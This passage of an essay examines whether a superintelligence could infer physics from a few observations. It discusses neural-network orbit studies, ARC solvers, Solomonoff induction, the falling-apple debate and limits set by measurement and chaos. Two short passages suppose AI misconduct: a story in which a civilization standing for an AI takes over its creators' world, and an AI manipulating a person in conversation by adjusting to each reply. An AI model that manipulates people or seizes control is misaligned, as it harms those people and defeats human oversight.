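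These methods use more computation to recover information that standard training missed, without adding evidence to the text. The point at which repetition stops helping therefore depends on the training method, and a much stronger system could get considerably more from the same tokens. We can't determine how much more from these experiments, because nobody knows how well an ideal reasoner would predict the same text. The experiments also measure how well systems predict more text of the same kind, which may not require understanding what produced it.

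### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

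1. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.
2. They checked its predictions for solar systems that were not in the training data. These were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.
3. They trained the network a little further on a small number of examples of a new task, such as stating the force on a planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to get the rest right.
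4. They searched for the formula that best described its answers.

The network predicted forces poorly. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time.

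This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The force depends on the planet's mass, but nobody could work out that mass from the positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar ranges of mass, and the search again produced a wrong law.

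The training data gave no reason to prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and both theories predicted the same positions. When theories fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the learner's prior assumptions, which in a neural network come from its design and training method.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changed those assumptions. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, without any indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. To find out what it had learned, they scored how well a linear formula could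 calculate various quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions supplied | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions computed something very close to Newton's force, while one given 100 fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it could average out noise over many positions, so selecting the best predictor would have meant selecting that network over the one that computed the force.

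The result is encouraging because Liu and colleagues didn't need to build the law of gravity into the network, but the network never produced an equation. They chose two positions because they already knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two, and they also knew to look for force. Someone studying an unknown system would have neither advantage.

The two studies show that a network can train on 20 billion tokens of accurate data without learning the underlying law, and that a small change in its assumptions can make the law learnable. They don't show that a stronger system would fail. Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system with ten of the forces filled in, and mostly did badly at predicting the remaining forces. But the prompt did not identify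 the numbers as forces, and much more capable models have since appeared.

### Learning from a single puzzle

The orbit network had plenty of data, but the ARC benchmark, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, provides only a few examples per puzzle. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

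*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, 2025) describes a solver that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts with a small, randomly initialized network and adjusts the parameters to make a compressed description of the puzzle's grids as short as possible. The solver's answer is the grid that this description produces in the empty place. This follows the same principle as Solomonoff induction, but searches over one network's parameters instead of all programs.

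The solver got 20% of the benchmark's evaluation puzzles right and about 35% of the easier training puzzles. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. So a system can sometimes find a rule from a handful of examples by favoring short descriptions, without earlier training.

However, the solver started with built-in assumptions. Liao and Gu, who knew what ARC puzzles look like, designed the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference to how it works, and gave it operations suited to shapes on a grid. ARC puzzles also have short rules and grids without noise, whereas most measurements of the physical world are noisy.

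Systems with extensive earlier training do far better. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another set of puzzles from the same benchmark, using a very large amount of computation. ARC's organisers have since released harder versions. Systems like o3 have already learned from enormous amounts of text, so their scores don't measure how much anyone could learn from the puzzle alone.

### Training networks to imitate Solomonoff induction

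One could train a network to do what a search would do, instead of running the search for every new problem. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* by running randomly generated programs on a universal machine, cutting off those that took too long, and training networks to predict the output. A network that predicted such data perfectly would approximate Solomonoff induction for that machine. Larger networks came closer, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequences.

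Sterkenburg notes that a growing literature uses Solomonoff induction to explain how modern networks learn, and this work is part of it. A trained network is an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument still applies to it. Its predictions also depend on the choice of universal machine, and the time limit removes slow programs from its training.

Achille and Soatto prove that if tasks came from the universal prior, past tasks would contain no information that could help solve new ones faster. Training on random programs can still be useful, because a network can learn from the computation itself, as AlphaZero did. But random programs contain no knowledge of the actual world for it to learn, such as how strong gravity is or what a leaf looks like.

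Real text, by contrast, keeps supplying such knowledge. Achille and Soatto adopt a conjecture that the information shared by two long stretches of human text grows as a power of their length. If so, a system that reads more text can keep getting faster at solving new problems. Systems with broad knowledge would then be able to learn from a few examples largely because they had already seen billions.

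### Reasoning from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed testing an AI system's scientific ability by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Albert Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so its equations would not be in the training data.

Such a system would have few new observations, but it could draw on a great deal of existing knowledge. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, a result based on many decades of observations.

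All this background knowledge makes general relativity much shorter to describe. With it, a system could search for theories that fit the known principles and then test whether they give the right figure for Mercury. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore computational, and that is where stronger systems have the most to gain. Success would be impressive evidence that a machine can find a deep theory in existing knowledge, but it would not show that a system without that knowledge could find the theory from a few observations.

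Any attempt to have a current model rediscover old science is compromised because the answer is already in the model's training data. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried to get around this by disguising the data. To test whether ChatGPT Pro would discover Kepler's ellipses, Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a star and a planet as seen from a second planet, removed the labels, and told the model that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment.

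During 67 minutes of work, the model found the main periods in the data and considered a combination of two circles, which amounts to both planets moving in circular orbits around the star. It never arrived at elliptical orbits, and its final report contained little about the second planet. When Panchekha supplied the right answer, the model agreed that the data supported it but could not fully reconstruct the orbits.

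This was a single informal run with an earlier model, and the false story may have misled it. Panchekha also suspects that not telling the model the numbers were angles on a sphere made the task too hard. Still, about 15,000 clean observations and a wide knowledge of mathematics were not enough in this run. Kepler knew that the data described planets, which ruled out a great many hypotheses.

A system trained only on old text could receive labelled data. The text would need careful preparation, because a single modern footnote or misdated book might reveal the theory. The supply of old text is also fixed and limited, so developers would have to repeat it during training. If the system failed, the cause might be weak reasoning, or it might equally be a training method that left much of the knowledge of 1911 unused.

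## Could a superintelligence infer physics from a falling apple?

The system in Hassabis's test would start with everything people had written by 1911, whereas the reasoner in Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple has only a webcam. *That Alien Message* argues for that claim with a story about how much a clever civilization might learn from a little data.

### The flickering stars

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change, one about every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a message of one bit a second. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture 512 groups wide. The flickering stops after 256 rows. The grid contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. A single frame from the robot's webcam,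 at 32 bits per pixel, is about sixteen times as large.

After years of work, scientists have two leading theories: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects but none of the favoured automata. The third grid shows how the objects' speeds change, so physicists revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. To avoid fooling themselves, some scientists form a theory from only the first 32 rows of a grid and test it on the other 224.

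Over the following millennia, people conclude that they live in a simulation and that the senders are slow and rather dim. The people eventually take over the senders' world. In the story, they represent an AI and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third video frame of a falling apple, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newtonian mechanics. It might guess the theory from one frame that showed a bent blade of grass. He believes our own civilization would think of it too, given ten years to study each frame.

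Solomonoff induction is the theoretical limit. Yudkowsky imagines simulating every universe with simple physics and looking for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Any bit of the message that correlates even slightly with a feature of the senders' world is then evidence about that feature. The civilization in the story comes nowhere near this limit.

Yudkowsky also says that, under this limit, one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit that has no correlation with a quantity reveals nothing about it. His argument therefore covers cases like the camera with its lens cap on. The remaining dispute is over how much relevant information a falling apple provides.

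### Thinking of a theory, ranking it and confirming it

titotal takes the passage to be about deduction. On that reading, a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames of the apple, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker. Much of the dispute comes from running together three achievements: thinking of a theory, ranking it highly and confirming it.

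A reasoner may be able to think of a theory without any observations. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start, so it includes general relativity before the first frame arrives. A bounded reasoner can't consider every hypothesis, but it could come across the equations while exploring mathematics, as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces some sixty years before Einstein used it. titotal accepts that an AI might invent the equations this way but sees little value in it, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law without deducing anything.

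Solomonoff induction ranks theories by their prior weights and likelihood ratios. Newton's theory and general relativity predict practically the same fall, so video of the apple doesn't affect which of them ranks higher, no matter how many frames it has.

To confirm a theory, we need observations for which it and its rivals predict measurably different results. For a falling apple, we can calculate how much the predictions differ.

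### What a webcam could measure

Suppose the webcam takes 60 frames a second and locates the apple with a typical random error of 1 mm. Three positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ give an estimate of the acceleration:

(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / (time between frames)².

If the apple's position in each frame of a 60-frame-per-second video has a typical error of 1 mm, an acceleration estimated from three consecutive frames has a typical error of √6 × 1 mm × (60 s⁻¹)², or about 8.8 m/s². The true acceleration is 9.8 m/s², so three frames barely show that the apple is accelerating. They also can't be used to test whether the acceleration is constant, because a curve with constant acceleration can pass exactly through any three points.

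A longer video is much better. With n evenly spaced frames, the error in the acceleration is about

27 × (error in position) / (√n × duration²).

Thirty frames of the apple falling 1.2 metres in half a second are enough to measure its acceleration to within about 0.02 m/s². The following table compares that error with the effects a physicist might look for, assuming a 100-gram apple.

| Quantity | Size in m/s² |
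|---|---|
| Acceleration of the apple | 9.8 |
| Reduction in the measured value due to air resistance | 0.06 |
| Error of the webcam's measurement | 0.02 |
| Change in gravity over one metre of height | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Relativistic correction to Newton's value | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pull of another apple half a metre away | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Newton's law implies that gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. To test this, the learner could compare falls at two heights a metre apart. Each pair of videos would provide about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about a billion pairs. Even with that many, errors shared by all the videos could ruin the result. If the air were one degree warmer at one height than at the other, the difference in buoyancy would change the apple's acceleration by about 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s², sixteen times the effect the learner was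 testing for.

General relativity would be even harder to infer. Its correction to Newton's prediction is less than one part in a billion, and a learner that didn't know the Earth's mass could explain it equally well by assuming a slightly heavier Earth.

As titotal notes, the classic evidence for general relativity came from astronomy. Part of it was the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which titotal gives as 38 arcseconds a century instead of 43. The theory also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse. In a webcam image 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 112 arcseconds, so a century of Mercury's discrepancy is less than half a pixel.

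### Two apples that do not attract each other

titotal argues that a video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton's theory. The apples fall side by side at the same rate, with no sign of pulling on each other.

Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each apple at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² is too low because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days titotal gives.

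The correction doesn't change the argument, because the webcam's error is still more than 700 million times the acceleration. During a half-second fall, each apple moves about three trillionths of a metre towards the other, a small fraction of an atom's width.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons by titotal's estimate, billions of times stronger than the other apple's pull. Random gusts would average out over enough videos. But the second apple might change the airflow so that it always nudges the two together, and no number of videos would separate that nudge from gravity. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance that twisted on a wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and titotal argues that nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

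The video of the two apples is evidence only against theories in which their attraction would be visible. A theory with a very weak attraction predicts the same video as a theory with none. A learner that doesn't know how strong gravity is would spread its belief over strong and weak attractions. The video would rule out the strong ones, so titotal is right that the learner would lose some confidence in attraction, but the video would not refute Newton.

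### Unseen causes

The webcam records the apple accelerating downwards, but titotal lists several explanations for this that do not involve attraction between masses. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or act on some unseen property like electric charge. Objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation requires an object outside the frame about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against such a theory. This overstates the penalty under Solomonoff induction, which depends on the length of the program rather than the size of the objects it describes. Writing 10²⁴ in place of 10⁻¹ takes only a few extra bits. The stronger objection is that the video gives no reason to include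 the planet, since "Everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s²" is shorter and predicts the fall just as well.

Einstein built general relativity on the local equivalence of gravity and acceleration, so a reasoner that seriously considered the accelerating spaceship as an alternative to gravity might be closer to general relativity than to Newton. But the idea would come from reflecting on the two explanations, since the apple would look the same under either one.

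Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim also point out that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions. If an influence spreads evenly from a point, the area it covers grows with the square of the distance, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. This is a good reason to consider the law, but three frames contain no sign that the force varies with distance at all.

titotal's last argument comes with a trick. The post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to work out how an AI might deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made without Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A reasoner that can't rule out living in a simulation has to consider any law that someone could program, and anyone simulating a falling apple would probably choose a simple one.

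A real photograph might contain traces of physics that computer graphics lack. Even a simulated picture provides some weak evidence about its maker's world, since that world must allow for computers and programmers. This reply fits Yudkowsky's idea of searching through whole universes, but it makes the task much harder, because the reasoner has to infer the laws of an unseen world from a picture that need not obey them.

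### Physics in a kilobyte, pictures in megabytes

In the debate that followed, the best defence of the claim compared the sizes of theories and data. General relativity and quantum field theory might each fit in less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits), while a few images contain megabytes. If each bit of data could halve the total probability of the theories still in contention, 8,000 bits would be enough to single out an 8,000-bit theory, and the images would contain thousands of times that many.

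But the laws of physics alone do not predict any pixels. A hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which specifies how a world described by those laws produces the observer's data. For the apple video, the rule has to locate a planet with apples and a camera pointed at one of them, then specify the format of the video file. Sceptics argued that the bridge rule would be much longer than the laws. One defender guessed that it might take about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video could be enough data, but nobody has worked out the actual figures.

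Some parts of a bridge rule are short. About 360 bits are enough to pick out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe and one hundredth of a second in its history. But this assumes that the program has already produced our universe in full detail. If chance played a part in the universe's history, the hypothesis must either specify the outcomes that led to this planet and this apple or give them a low probability. The program also has to turn the physical state of a camera sensor into the right string of bits. If people could recognise the number format in the first LessWrong decoding contest, a superintelligence might well work out a simple image format, but compressed video would be harder.

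The bridge rule matters when we compare a physical description of the scene with a graphics program that draws a red shape and moves it downwards at a constant acceleration. If the physical description is 900,000 bits longer but does 0.01 bit per pixel better at predicting new detail in every frame, it gains about 20,700 bits a frame and overtakes the graphics program after 44 frames. But if the detail stays the same, the graphics program can copy it from the first frame, so the physical description gains its 20,700 bits only once and never catches up.

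A deep theory does best on varied data because it can explain many things with the same few laws. An hour of video showing fires, magnets, waves and the night sky would do far more to offset the theory's length, by shortening the description of the data, than video of another falling apple.

Solomonoff induction also penalizes a bit in the bridge rule as much as a bit in the laws. It may therefore prefer strange, complicated laws that come close to describing the pixels directly over simple laws that need a long bridge rule. Physicists avoid this by keeping the laws separate from the camera that recorded the evidence. The length of the bridge rule hardly affects the comparison between Newton's theory and general relativity, which need nearly the same rule, but it does affect how both compare with a program that draws apples.

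### Which theory of gravity is simpler?

titotal assumes that Newton's theory is simpler, in which case there is no reason to consider general relativity until some observation demands it. This is less obvious than it sounds. Einstein's equation fits on one short line:

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The symbols abbreviate ten linked equations about the curvature of space and time, which are much longer when written out. But Newton's law also has unstated assumptions, including flat space and a universal time. A reader commenting on the technology newsletter Understanding AI defends the apple passage by pointing out that Newtonian gravity is itself strange, because it acts instantly across any distance.

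Some people judge a theory's simplicity by how much code it would take to simulate it. Others object that this confuses a simple theory with one that is easy to compute. The definition of Kolmogorov complexity partly supports both. A hypothesis is a program that outputs predictions, so its length includes the instructions for solving the equations. However, running time doesn't count, so those instructions can describe an impractically slow method in a few lines. The equation on paper therefore understates the theory's complexity, and practical simulation code overstates it because much of that code is there to save time.

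The answer also depends on background knowledge. General relativity was much shorter to describe given what Einstein already knew. A reasoner that has seen only three frames lacks that knowledge, unless it has somehow worked it out by itself.

### What the light could reveal

If a picture contains clues to deep physics, they may be in the light rather than the apple's fall. Shadows show where the light comes from. Drops of water on the apple bend light, and coloured fringes at the edges of objects show that the lens bends some colours more than others. Sunlight has roughly the spectrum of a hot body, and Max Planck's attempt in 1900 to explain such spectra began quantum theory. A reasoner might also infer Maxwell's equations from light, and relativity from those equations.

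Readers of *That Alien Message* made a similar list for a video of a falling rock. One suggested that an AI could learn the strength of gravity, the density of the air, what the rock is made of, how the camera works and which colours its makers can see. Another replied that the video might be too coarse to reveal the air's density, and that a colour camera destroys most of the information in a spectrum.

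The first reply depends on how many falls the AI sees. With the webcam described above, one fall isn't enough to distinguish air resistance from slightly weaker gravity, but about a dozen would be. Even then, the AI couldn't work out the density of the air without knowing the mass of the object.

The objection about spectra is more serious. A camera reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Even a coarse spectrum has 31 values, one for every 10 nanometres of wavelength from 400 to 700, so infinitely many spectra produce the same pixel. Hydrogen in the Sun's atmosphere absorbs a narrow band of red light, but this removes less than 1% of what reaches the red channel, and slightly dimmer red light would have the same effect. A cheap prism in front of the lens would do more to reveal that band than any analysis of the original picture.

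An intelligent observer could probably learn a lot of geometry and optics from one good photograph. Inferring relativity would be much less secure, because a webcam doesn't measure the speed of light or show how charges and magnets behave.

### Upper limits and forecasts

Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a limit is modest just because it exists. A supernova's power output is limited, for example, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. The warning is fair, but we can't infer from a very high limit how close a real system will come to it. Yudkowsky would even bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently. The essay therefore offers Solomonoff induction as an upper limit, and people who quote the apple passage as a prediction about future AI claim more than Yudkowsky does.

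An upper limit mainly shows what intelligence cannot do. A forecast of how a particular system will perform also has to account for factors such as its computing power, what it already knows and which experiments it can carry out.

Commenters on *That Alien Message* raised the question of how much data a more efficient reasoner would save. Suppose one reasoner eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation and another eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion equally likely hypotheses, the first needs 30 observations and the second 73. However many hypotheses there are, the slower reasoner needs about 2.4 times as many observations. A superintelligence could have a far larger advantage over us, but only where the observations distinguish between the hypotheses.

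People disagree about how far an intelligence could surpass human performance. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion, describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually yields very little, and thinks individual humans have not quite reached the bound. Yudkowsky, by contrast, puts even Einstein "a million light-years" from efficient use of data.

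The apple video suggests that the answer depends on what the superintelligence is trying to infer. If the errors in the 30 positions are random and follow a bell curve, a student with a spreadsheet can extract all the information the positions contain about the acceleration by fitting a curve. A superintelligence could not reduce the error of 0.02 m/s² without other information. But the student ignores nearly everything else in the picture, and a better reasoner might learn much more from it.

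The economist Jones opens a paper on AI with a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence and asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. In the falling-apple example, the camera limits how much physics a superintelligence could infer.

### Why inference takes many steps

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, grants for the sake of argument that three frames might contain enough information to discover gravity, but its author doubts that any system could discover it starting from nothing. The essay separates the maximum inference, which is everything that follows from the data, from the much smaller part that a system can work out.

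According to the essay, learners progress by storing abstractions and reusing them. A child who has memorized the one-digit multiplication table can use it to multiply long numbers, and nobody learns to raise numbers to powers without first learning to multiply. If a system appears to skip steps, it must have learned them earlier or received them from its designers. On this view, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is impossible, because most of what we call intelligence is accumulated knowledge.

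The argument fits earlier results on conditional complexity and Levin search, in which past data make useful programs shorter to describe and so easier to find. But the essay does not show how many steps discovering gravity takes, and its author concedes that the number might be small.

One of the essay's examples suggests some caution about declaring problems impossible. The essay claims that solving the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take more work for a couple of hundred cities than the lifetime of the universe allows. That is true of trying every route, since 200 cities have about 10^372 of them. But researchers have proved which route is shortest for a problem with 85,900 points by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Good methods can skip most of the steps that a naive method needs, though people had to discover those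 methods first.

Readers also objected that AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess theory starting from the rules alone. It played about 44 million games against itself to do this, but needed only hours. This supports the claim that learning takes many steps, but also shows that a machine can complete them quickly.

The other objection was that the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so whatever helps children learn quickly must have a fairly short description. The author replied that the machinery that turns DNA into a person also contains information. Even if a gigabyte is about right, evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find it.

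### Ceilings on prediction

Learning the laws of physics would not make everything predictable. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask whether some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that even a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow could not do them well. Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

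Weather forecasts are the standard example of how small measurement errors limit prediction. They are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the historical climate. If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days, and a million times more precisely by twenty. Quantum mechanics also prevents perfectly precise measurements, and Heninger and Johnson point out that atomic-scale uncertainty can affect large-scale motion surprisingly soon.

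The ceiling applies to particular outcomes more than to general patterns. A forecaster who can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year may still know how often it rains in that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns we have missed, but in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

These limits are compatible with Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which compares M only with a predictor that knows the true distribution μ. A small total error therefore means that the learner eventually predicts about as well as anyone could, but even the best possible forecasts of weather far in the future are not very accurate.

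Chaos is a different obstacle from the one in the apple video. An apple's fall is easy to predict without knowing its cause, while a physicist may know every relevant law of the atmosphere and still be unable to predict next month's weather. Sensitivity to small differences can help someone learn a law, because it makes effects too small to see into large ones. For a similar reason, the parameters of the simplest unstable series, with ρ above 1, could be learned exponentially fast.

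Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, although they regard it as unsettled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. This unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to control people precisely over long periods. But a manipulator might not need long forecasts. An AI in conversation with someone could adjust to each reply, much as a sailor who can't predict every gust can still reach port by correcting course after each one.

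### Starting with knowledge and instruments

The scientists in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* also start with a great deal of background knowledge, the y of the earlier discussion. When the first star flickers, they already have calculus, vector spaces and centuries of physics. One reader observed that their success is believable because they can compare the message with a world they know.

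A reader of the 2024 animated version of *That Alien Message* objected that the story's humans can also experiment and compute with everything in their universe, whereas an AI has only the hardware and data that people give it. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor but said it still helped show why a very superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. The story can serve that purpose even if the claim about the apple is false, because the danger doesn't depend on an AI learning physics from three frames.

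A real system would hardly be limited to three frames, as titotal acknowledges. One reply to *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* points out that an AI needn't come near the theoretical limit, because the internet offers tens of thousands of years of video and audio and hundreds of terabytes of text. A system trained on this data would already know general relativity from textbooks, so it wouldn't need to infer it from a falling apple.

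It is harder to say what such a system could learn beyond existing human knowledge. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a shortage of data would slow rapid AI progress without stopping it. Today's systems need far more examples than people do, but AI systems doing AI research might invent a learning method that needs no more than a person. Forethought expects such a method to work well outside the data centre, since a good learning method usually carries over to new tasks even when a trained network does not. AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and go with the same learning method.

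If this happens, each new skill could require far less data. But Forethought still expects the system to need data about each job, which it thinks developers could gather in a few months. A better learning method learns more from each example, but it can't supply facts about a factory or a disease that no available data reflect, so the system would still need practice or experiments to learn some things.

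Yudkowsky seems to allow for this in his 2025 book with Nate Soares. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, they concede that sophisticated prediction sometimes requires real-world experiments. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than we do, because it could choose them better and think longer about each result.

A superintelligence could also use better instruments. A modern gravimeter drops a small reflector in a vacuum and times the fall with a laser. It measures acceleration to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ m/s², so it easily detects the change in gravity over a metre, which a webcam would need a billion pairs of videos to detect. General relativity predicts that a clock runs slightly faster when raised. In 2010, physicists in Colorado compared two extremely precise clocks and detected this effect for a height difference of 33 centimetres,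 which changes a clock's rate by about 4 parts in 10¹⁷. Anyone with access to those clocks could test this prediction in the laboratory, whether or not they were superintelligent.
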